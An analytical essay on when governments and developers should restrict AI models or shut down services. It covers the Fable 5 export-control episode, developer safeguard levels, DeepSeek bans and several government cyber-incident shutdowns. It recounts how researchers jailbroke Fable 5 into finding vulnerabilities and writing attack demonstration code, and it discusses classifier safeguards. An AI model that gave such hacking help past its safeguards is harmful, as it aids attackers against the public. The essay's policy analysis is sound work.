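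An adversary's fear depends on three doubtful claims: that AI could give a country decisive superiority, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would then use it to destroy or subjugate others. Suppose the adversary puts these at 50, 50 and 40 per cent, each assuming the earlier claims are true. It then sees a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If it would take preventive action at anything above 8 per cent, persuading it to lower only the last figure to 30 per cent would be enough, because the total would fall to 7.5 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a promise may not need to be fully convincing to prevent a war.

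A government can make a promise more believable by ensuring that it would suffer for breaking it. A president might declare publicly that the country will respect others' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. Patell and Guest see two difficulties with this. The gains from dominating the world might be so large that an aggressive government would pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough, then accept the damage. Intentions can also change. Even an adversary that trusts today's leaders may fear how power will change them, or fear their successors. American voters also might not punish a leader who broke a promise to an enemy.

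The alternative is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that would make it hard or impossible for the United States to threaten its adversaries' survival. This would deal with both difficulties, since a later government's intentions would not matter. Patell and Guest consider options such as writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave and using hardware to prevent models from having certain abilities. Some of their stronger mechanisms depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. They accept that these measures would probably not fully reassure an adversary that was certain both that the United States would gain decisive superiority and that it wanted to use it.

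## Restricting an AI model or supplier

Patell and Guest propose guarantees under which a country would limit its own AI to reassure its rivals. Developers and governments already limit individual models because someone might use them to do harm. The portal's owner had an alert with a specific cause, but an official considering withdrawing a model often has no suspect, because the people she fears are future users who may not have decided on anything yet.

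A widely used model almost certainly has some users who intend harm, even if nobody knows which ones. If 200 million people use it and one in a million wants to attack somebody, 200 of them are would-be attackers. Officials can therefore assume that hostile users exist and concentrate on how much the model would help them.

### Marginal risk

Most of those attackers could use another tool. The marginal risk of a model is the risk it adds beyond what other available systems already make possible:

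marginal risk = expected loss with the model available − expected loss with it withdrawn but substitutes still in use

Withdrawing the model is worthwhile if this difference exceeds the value its legitimate users lose. Suppose criminals use a model to attack public services like the portal 100 times a month. Six per cent of the attacks succeed and each success costs 5 million euros, so the expected loss is 30 million euros a month. The table shows how much withdrawing the model for a month might save.

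| Situation | Attacks that succeed | Expected loss (€ million) | Saving (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model available | 6% | 30.0 | |
| Withdrawn, and attackers have no AI substitute | 2% | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Withdrawn, and attackers switch to another model | 5% | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Withdrawn, attackers switch, and defenders lose it too | 6.5% | 32.5 | −2.5 |

The last row accounts for the help defenders would lose in finding flaws. By June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos had found 23,019 issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026).

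However, defenders can also switch tools. If another model finds flaws nearly as well, withdrawing the first one does little to hinder either attackers or defenders. A restriction has its largest effect, good or bad, when the model can do something that no other model can.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two ways for a government to decide which models to control. An incremental-risk approach restricts a model if it materially expands what an adversary could do. A capability-based approach restricts any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models already have it. The incremental-risk approach spares developers and their customers restrictions that would deny an adversary little. But officials may not be able to prove that an ability is new until it has already spread, when the government can't take it back. Hoefer also doubts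 that agencies know enough about the world's models to judge what a new one adds, and expects them to drift towards the capability-based approach because it is easier to run.

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. If ten successive models each raise expected losses by 7 per cent, every release looks minor, but together they nearly double the losses. And if two models are equally dangerous, withdrawing only one achieves nothing, while withdrawing both might achieve a lot. A government that assesses marginal risk one model at a time can miss both problems. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), published by Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, recommends that developers measure increases in risk against "appropriate base cases". One remedy is to use a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given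 year, alongside the current one.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a single model. Mythos 5 went to a few vetted organisations for defensive work through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards meant to stop users from accessing its hacking skills. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. The marginal risk of Fable 5 therefore depended mostly on whether its safeguards worked.

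Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). The officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

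Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no further details.

A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5.21 p.m. It forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m. Officials probably expected this, because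 the company says they had asked for a complete takedown that afternoon.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. He relied on a rule that allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence will obtain or use a technology, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The other reasons come from officials' remarks and press reports.

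David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it imposed the controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the matter seriously.

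*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that concern about unauthorised Chinese access was another reason. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, but Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when asked. Some reports named SK Telecom, which denied any links to China. One report said a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Hoefer notes that this report had a single source and that Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

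The letter's terms fit the concern about China better than the concern about the jailbreak. The letter left Americans free to use Fable, although an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could. But it also covered British and Japanese security teams, which was not obviously necessary for a rule written with Chinese intelligence in mind.

An administration official gave Axios a broader reason, saying that other models were not a national security threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. Any model at or above that level, the official said, would have to go through the administration. This reasoning sounds like Hoefer's incremental test because it singles out the most capable model. But the official's standard measures what the model could do without its safeguards, while Amazon's report was about what one jailbreak had got past them.

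### What other models could do

Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake, published its objections the same evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws Fable had found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no developer could release a new one, because perfect resistance to jailbreaks did not seem possible.

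Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Three less capable models (its own Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the attack demonstration. If those results are right, what Amazon had shown added almost no risk, and a foreign attacker who lost access to Fable could have used Kimi instead.

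The tests are limited because Anthropic ran them and because they cover only the flaws in one report. The same method might have produced something worse against a different target. Anthropic's first statement didn't mention that Fable had written code demonstrating an attack, which makes the government's alarm a little easier to understand.

The jailbreak was also poor evidence that Fable's safeguards were weak, though officials could cite it as a sign of that whatever it had exposed so far. Anthropic had predicted at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks, since every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to them. Suppose testers find a narrow jailbreak within days in 95 per cent of models with weak safeguards and 80 per cent of models with strong ones. An official who had thought Fable's safeguards 10 per cent likely to be weak should raise her estimate only to 12 per cent. A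 universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of hacking tasks, would have been much stronger evidence, but by Anthropic's account nobody had found one.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence. Export law also has a "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two weaknesses in the department's use of these powers. First, the provision cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, such as Russia and China, but the order applied to all foreign nationals. Second, a person who sends Fable a prompt may not have received any technology.

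Such a user never sees the model's source code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. The export bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government might reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The essay points out that engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and that the rules still exclude finished programs from deemed exports.

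Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more willing to accept the government's authority. He wrote *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He thought some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But to block all foreign access on that ground, the government would have to show that Fable's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point the two sides disputed. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

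In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer, Loveless, finds the government's case persuasive. If officials believe that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the conservative course is to stop access before settling the technical questions. The portal's owner could use the same argument for going offline while her engineers investigate. But their investigation took hours, while the Fable controls lasted 18 days, even though anyone with access to other models could have checked Anthropic's main claim quickly.

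According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" rather than on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

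### What came before the reversal

Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether the worrying ability was unique to Anthropic's models and what it would take to lift the controls. A company that used the models sued on 23 June.

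Three days later Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote in his letter that the government had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that suitable safeguards were in place, but that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners.

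Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. This sequence makes sense if the main danger comes from unknown users, because the government could check each organisation on a list but not hundreds of millions of members of the public. It also suggests that withdrawing Mythos 5 had been the least useful part of the original order, since it took the tool mainly from vetted defenders. CEPA, a research organisation focused on US-European relations, argued that the shutdown hurt defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground.

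On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that he cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

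Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked more harmless coding requests. When that happens, Fable's users get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8, so a false alarm gives them a lower-quality answer rather than none. This is a middle option, like the portal's read-only mode.

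Outsiders can't tell which of these changes persuaded the government. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, it is hard to see why the government needed to keep Fable offline until Anthropic had strengthened them. The commitments may have mattered more. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools" to limit their models if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing new ones with the government before release. Officials may find a restriction useful for the leverage it gives them over a developer even when it prevents little harm, which is a reason to ask for a separate estimate of the harm it prevents.

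To make such estimates more consistent, Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposes four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily others can find it

The first criterion is the same as marginal risk. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on it if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic has not yet proposed a score at which a government should act.

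### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

Developers sometimes restrict their own models on evidence that they admit is inconclusive. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could not rule out this capability in Opus 4, as it had for every earlier model, but it had not determined that Opus 4 had it.

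One piece of evidence was a small trial in which people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. The trial measured marginal risk directly, because it compared the model with what people could use instead. But a written plan is far from an actual weapon, and the trial had too few participants to give a precise ratio.

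OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. It treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Because of this rating, OpenAI applied closer monitoring and stricter refusals on those subjects. People could still use the agent normally for most other purposes.

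Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the top level in its framework for dangerous abilities. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began a limited release. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

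The August pause was a good example of restricting something while tests continue, because few people outside the company lost anything and the answer came in 25 days. The precautions on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent applied to products in public use but covered a narrow range of requests. In all these cases, the developer restricted its own product and so bore some of the losses. That makes needless restriction less likely, but it also gives the developer a reason to restrict too little, since other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack.

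### The average estimate or the upper bound

A developer can judge whether a model probably has a dangerous ability from its best estimate, but to rule the ability out it has to look at the upper end of the range. Suppose the developer's limit were a threefold improvement in a trial like the one with Opus 4. The estimate of 2.5 would be under the limit, but the upper bound might well exceed it, because such a small trial leaves open the possibility that the true figure is above three.

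The same choice arises when a government has a range of estimates for the harm a model would add. Under an average test, the government restricts the model if the mean estimate is above a limit. Under an upper-bound test, it restricts the model if a high percentile of the estimates, such as the 95th, is above the limit. In the table, the limit is 10 million euros a year, the amount the restriction would cost.

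| Estimate of the added loss | Average (€ million) | 95th percentile (€ million) | Average test | Upper-bound test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of €1 million, 10% chance of €60 million | 6.9 | 60 | Leave alone | Restrict |
| 96% chance of €1 million, 4% chance of €60 million | 3.4 | 1 | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| 96% chance of €1 million, 4% chance of €1,000 million | 41.0 | 1 | Restrict | Leave alone |

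The cost-loss rule uses the average. A government that makes many such decisions will lose least over time by following the rule, provided its estimates are sound. In the first row, a government using an upper-bound test would spend 10 million euros to avoid an expected loss of 6.9 million.

There are still good reasons to consider the upper bound. The average may be unreliable when nobody has seen the harm happen, and a developer that wants to release a model may bias its estimate downwards. Developers also have more reason to do research under an upper-bound test. If further testing cuts the chance of the large loss from 10 to 4 per cent, as in the second row, the developer can lift the restriction, whereas an average test would not have restricted the model in the first place.

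The third row shows that an upper-bound test is not always the more cautious one. A loss with a 4 per cent chance lies beyond the 95th percentile, so the test doesn't count it, however large it is. A regulator who worries about rare disasters would need a higher percentile or, better, both tests.

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Raman and colleagues recommend building a margin of safety into such thresholds, which moves an average test some way towards an upper-bound test. They favour "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are scarce, and they warn that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. Such wide ranges are a problem for any risk-based threshold and are one reason developers tend to base theirs on a model's abilities,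 which they can test, even though abilities are only a rough guide to harm.

Anthropic applies the same reasoning to single requests. Its classifiers have what it calls a safety margin, so they block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. These classifiers have the same base-rate problem as intrusion detectors. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous, a classifier that caught 99 per cent of dangerous requests and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless ones would block about 100 harmless requests for every dangerous one.

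### The bans on DeepSeek

The uncertainty about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was over what the Chinese government might do with access to users' data. DeepSeek released a powerful, cheap model in January 2025, and its app became popular worldwide within days. The app stored users' data in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. An official who pasted a confidential document into the app might therefore be giving it to the Chinese government, whether or not DeepSeek wanted that.

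Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, after finding its answers about its practices insufficient. Taiwan barred government departments from using the service. Australia removed it from federal government systems and devices on 4 February, on the advice of its security agencies, but left private citizens free to use it. South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek suspend new downloads in mid-February, but people who already had the app could keep it.

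These governments could justify their bans without showing that Chinese intelligence had read anything. Suppose giving up DeepSeek would cost a ministry 20,000 euros in lost convenience, and a leak of its documents would cost 2 million. A ban that prevented the leak would be justified if the probability of a leak were at least 1 per cent. The cost of the ban is low because civil servants can switch to another chatbot, and their switching also makes the ban more effective. An attacker who loses Fable looks for another tool that does the same harm, whereas a civil servant who loses DeepSeek only wants help with her work. If the replacement keeps its data out of China, the ban removes nearly all of this risk.

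That argument applies to the app but not to every use of the model. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, and a ministry that runs them on its own servers sends no data to the company. Banning that use would require different evidence and a different reason, such as a fear that the model writes insecure code.

South Korea's regulator then gathered evidence and announced in April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. It said the text of users' prompts had gone to an affiliate of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The findings did not show that the Chinese state had obtained the data. Downloads resumed on 28 April after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy.

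The United States has also barred an American AI supplier from government work, for a different reason. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they could not agree, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term it had never before applied to an American business. Anthropic had stated openly which uses it would refuse, so the government did not have to guess at a hidden intent. A department may reasonably choose another supplier over such a disagreement, but the designation also stopped defence contractors from using the models on Pentagon work. Rozenshtein calls the designation "legally dubious", and Anthropic has challenged it in court.

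| Restriction | Stated ground | Scope | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | All foreign nationals, and in practice every user | None in the order; Anthropic published its own tests |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Could not rule out serious help with weapons | Weapons-related requests to one model, and security for its weights | Results of Anthropic's tests |
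| OpenAI's "High" rating for ChatGPT agent | Precaution without definitive evidence | Biological and chemical requests | Results of OpenAI's tests |
| OpenAI's limits on Astra | Possible, then declared, Critical hacking ability | Some internal work, then advanced hacking requests | OpenAI's account of its rating |
| Australia's DeepSeek ban | Foreign access to government data | Federal systems and devices | The conclusion, but not the full assessment |
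| South Korea's DeepSeek suspension | Compliance with privacy law | New downloads | Findings on where the data went |

The order on Fable 5 affected far more people than the others and came with the least evidence. Some secrecy was reasonable, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But the Commerce Department could have named the models it had compared with Fable, and said whether they could do the same things, without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

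## Carrying out a restriction, lifting it and judging the decision

Six days after the order on Fable 5, members of Congress were asking the Commerce Department what it would take to lift the controls. An official can decide what lifting a restriction would require, who may act and on what evidence before she imposes it. The experience of four public bodies that closed services in the autumn of 2026 is a useful guide to what to prepare.

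### Four shutdowns

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which administers pensions and benefits for around 20 million people, reportedly closed its online services before it said that anyone had meant harm. The DWP took down all of them at about 9 p.m. on 26 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Welfare and Pension Services Taken Offline Following Cyber Incident*, and the next day it announced only a "cyber incident". On 28 November it confirmed a deliberate attempt to get into its systems, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026).

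FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. On 24 November it disclosed that someone had gained access to a limited part of its systems and that it had taken some systems offline as a precaution.

In Czechia, an intruder broke into the software for editing the government's Citizen Portal on 29 November and altered several pages. The Digital and Information Agency closed the portal. As a precaution it also closed the Public Administration Portal and eDoklady, an app that holds a digital copy of the national identity card, according to Biometric Update's *Czech digital ID app eDoklady goes offline after Citizen Portal hack*.

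The table sets these beside the European Commission's case, as each stood in early December.

| | European Commission | DWP | FinCEN | Czechia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known early on | An intrusion, detected on 22 October and confirmed on 26 October | An incident of unknown cause | Unauthorised access to some systems | Altered pages on one portal |
| Closed | Several staff applications, and the EU Academy training site | Reportedly all online services | Some systems, which it did not name | The portal and two other services |
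| Length | About ten days for payslips and medical claims | Six days for Universal Credit, about a week for pension accounts, longer for others | No date given for full restoration | Two days |
| From detection to public notice | 28 days | About a day | Unknown | Same day |
| Data taken | Names and e-mail addresses, number of people unknown | No evidence of loss so far | Not disclosed | No sign of a leak |

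None of the four has publicly named a culprit. The altered Czech page carried the words "Hacked by Gothic Panda Enterprises", and Gothic Panda is one name for a Chinese hacking group. Jakub Šuman of the security company Eset said that such targets fit the group's profile, but that the message could also be a false trail, according to UNN's *Hackers "paralyzed" the Czech Republic's key state digital services* (2026).

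FinCEN has disclosed the least. Companies that file reports in automated batches had seen failures since 18 November, but FinCEN has not confirmed that the intrusion caused them, according to Network Security Magazine's *U.S. Treasury's FinCEN Takes Some Systems Offline After Cyber Intrusion*. FinCEN's relief for late reports also starts on 18 November, which suggests a link.

The Commission has not said when it shut down each application. The payslip and medical systems came back in the week of 16 November after more than ten days of disruption, according to Dnews' Greek summary of *Politico*'s reporting. They seem to have gone down in early November, about two weeks after the Commission detected the intrusion. Either the Commission was slow to shut them down as a precaution, or the attackers reached them late.

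On 19 November the Commission's spokesperson said there was no evidence of a breach affecting "Commission staff as a whole", Help Net Security reported. Four days later he confirmed that attackers had taken personal data from EU Academy, which offers courses to people outside the EU institutions, according to Associated Press' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026). Both statements can be true because the first covered only staff.

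### Authority and triggers

A service needs one named person who may close it and a deputy who can act when she is asleep or travelling. If this arrangement has failed, the log will include a delay during which nobody learned anything new. If the benefits portal stayed open for three hours while staff looked for someone with the authority to close it, the expected loss would be 100,000 euros. The DWP has not said who ordered its shutdown, but that person could be reached at nine in the evening.

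The next step is to set triggers, conditions that call for a particular measure. A current American example is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on 10 June. Four facts decide how quickly a federal civilian agency must fix a flaw:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the public internet
- whether CISA lists the flaw as one that attackers already use
- whether an attacker could automate the whole attack
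- how much control a successful attacker would gain

ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026) reports that in the worst cases the agency has three days to patch and must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch. None of the four facts depends on who is attacking or why, so an agency can apply the rule without knowing either.

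When staff keep overriding a trigger, that is a sign it is a poor one. According to the portal's figures, the alert for automated probing goes off on about 30 days a year. Closing the portal every time would cost 11.9 million euros a year, and the owner's staff would soon look for reasons to keep it open.

She can do better by also considering a sign of intent. Suppose half of the alerts caused by hostile operators mainly involve the pages that display claimants' records, compared with a tenth of the alerts from stray agents and harmless causes. When an alert shows that pattern, the probability of a hostile operator is 55 per cent and the target is probably the records, which read-only mode hardly protects, so she should take the portal offline. Without the pattern, the probability is 12 per cent and any hostile operator probably wants money, so read-only mode is the better choice. Under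 this rule, she would close the portal on about 5 days a year and make it read-only on another 24, at a total cost of 4.6 million euros.

The owner should keep the pattern confidential, since an attacker who knew it could force a closure by requesting pages that match it. She should also avoid a trigger that requires confirmed attacks, because for the PHP flaws it would have been met days too late.

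### A narrow measure and a substitute

The person in charge then picks the narrowest measure that prevents enough of the loss. FinCEN left its filing website running and closed only some of the systems behind it. While it traced the intruder's path, the Czech agency took a broader measure and closed two services in which it had reported no intrusion.

Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio praised the DWP's shutdown on the day of the announcement, but also called such measures a "symptom of limited containment", according to ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*. He argued that public networks are so large and interconnected that an organisation often can't tell how far an attacker has moved, so it has to switch everything off. Illumio sells software for dividing networks into sealed parts, so he has an interest in saying this. Still, an organisation can only close one part of a network if it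 has separated that part from the rest.

The restriction was too narrow if the intruder is found in something it left open. It was probably too wide if engineers reopen a system without having found, changed or checked anything in it.

People who depend on the service also need another way to get what it provided. In October 2025, Britain's cyber security chief, Richard Horne, said every organisation should plan how it would operate without its IT (The Independent, *Prepare to work without IT at all, warns UK cyber chief*). The DWP kept the most important function going by continuing its regular payments, about 2.5 million a day worth some £1.3 billion, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*.

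New claimants were worse off because they could not apply online, and even after Universal Credit returned, they had to prove their identity by telephone or at a Jobcentre. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* promised to backdate delayed claims where appropriate and not to penalise people who missed appointments because of the attack. It also asked people to telephone only if their problem was urgent, and kept the helplines to their usual hours, so they were closed over the weekend after the shutdown. Urgent cases depended on those telephone lines because backdated money would come too late to pay for food during the delay.

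FinCEN gave banks until 30 December to file certain reports that had fallen due since 18 November, according to IBTimes UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (2026). The extension protects the banks from penalties, but investigators may receive reports up to six weeks late. FinCEN therefore kept a hotline open for urgent suspicions, according to CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*.

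In Czechia, the police told people to carry their plastic identity cards as a substitute. There seems to have been no substitute for extracts from the weapons register, which the police could no longer issue.

When a substitute fails, calls go unanswered, people miss deadlines, and some arrive in person because nothing else worked. The owner should count these incidents during the closure, both to spot the failure and to correct her estimate of how much harm the closure does.

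### Writing down the reasons

Before the result is known, the decision-maker should record the explanations she considered, their probabilities, the losses and costs she assumed, and the options she rejected. The portal's entry could be four lines long: the probabilities (hostile operator 0.20, stray agent 0.22, harmless cause 0.58); the expected loss (1.20 million euros); the choice (offline at 0.40 million, preferred to read-only mode by 0.06 million); and the next review (in six hours).

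Memory is a poor substitute for such a record. In 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probabilities of various results of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their estimates. Most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. An official who closed a service without a record may likewise come to believe she knew all along what the investigation would find.

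If this step has failed, the people involved will give different reasons afterwards or say that another office did the analysis.

### Reopening

A closure should come with a review time and conditions for ending it. The portal's owner might require that the engineers have fixed the weakness, that no bank details have changed without explanation since the alert, and that the expected loss from another day open is below 0.2 million euros. If that loss is between 0.2 and 1.0 million, she should reopen in read-only mode.

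She also has to decide what happens if the review time passes and nobody acts. If the closure continues, claimants suffer for the oversight. If the portal reopens fully, an intruder may get back in. She could have the portal switch to read-only mode instead. By her original figures, that is worth only 0.06 million euros a day less than staying offline, so a forgotten review would do little damage.

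The Czech agency said on 30 November that all three services were technically ready, but it held them back for security checks, according to ČT24's *Portály občana a veřejné správy a eDoklady zůstávají po kyberútoku dál nedostupné*. It tested them overnight and began restoring them shortly after 9 a.m. the next day. The DWP restored its services in phases. State pension and child maintenance accounts were back by 4 December, after Universal Credit, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*. The department gave no dates in advance and argued that a hasty return could create a much bigger risk for customers. That may be right, but without published conditions for restoring the services, outsiders could not tell whether caution or a shortage of engineers was causing the delay.

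A service that reopens and soon closes again may have reopened too early. The Commission's payslip system failed briefly on 18 November, days after its return, though the cause is not public. Further outages can also be a normal part of recovery. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană confirmă că atacul cibernetic a compromis date personale* reports that two commissioners told staff to expect more of them while engineers installed updates.

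### Telling the people affected

The Commission's spokesperson defended four weeks of silence by saying that measures against a cyber campaign stay out of public view "for them to be effective". Staff who could not use the payslip system also learned little. According to Dnews, the IT department replied that there was a "general functionality" problem and did not mention an attack.

Keeping secret how investigators are tracking an intruder can be very useful. Hiding the closure of an application protects much less, because the intruder can see that he has lost access. It also leaves people whose data he may have unaware that they should be suspicious of the e-mails they receive.

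When the Commission did warn EU Academy's users, it put a notice on the website and did not write to them individually. IT Masters Mag's *Comisión Europea confirma ciberataque asistido por AI* (2026) pointed out that users had little reason to visit the site, because another notice had said it would be down from 11 November to 14 January 2027. The Commission has not said whether the attack was the reason for the closure.

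The Czech agency apologised for the outage and for saying so little about it, according to ČT24's *Portály občana a veřejné správy a eDoklady postupně obnovují provoz*. It had put no information page on the closed portals because it was preserving evidence, and it promised to find a way to inform users there in future. An owner could preserve evidence and still inform users by preparing such a page on a separate server. The DWP communicated better than the others, and within days it had published answers on payments, penalties, data and whom to call.

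This step has failed if users learn of an attack from a newspaper or if many people call the helpline without needing to.

### Advice to disconnect and orders to do so

So far the service's owner has made the decision, but a national cyber agency may also tell her to disconnect. Whether she has to obey depends on the country and the kind of organization she works for.

American federal law lets the government issue an emergency directive to a civilian agency over a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, so it can act before it has proof. CISA used this power when attackers were exploiting flaws in two Ivanti remote-access products. CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* (2024) required agencies to disconnect every copy by 11.59 p.m. on 2 February. Attackers had found ways around the earlier protections and could hide their traces from the detection tool, so an agency couldn't rely on a check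 that found nothing.

The order required agencies to export a device's settings, reset it to its factory state and rebuild it before reconnecting it, according to SC Media's *Federal agencies have until Feb 3 to disconnect Ivanti VPNs* (2024). Ivanti patched a further flaw on 8 February, and CISA's *Supplemental Direction V2* (2024) gave agencies that had already reconnected until 12 February to install the update, while those that had stayed disconnected did not have to do anything more.

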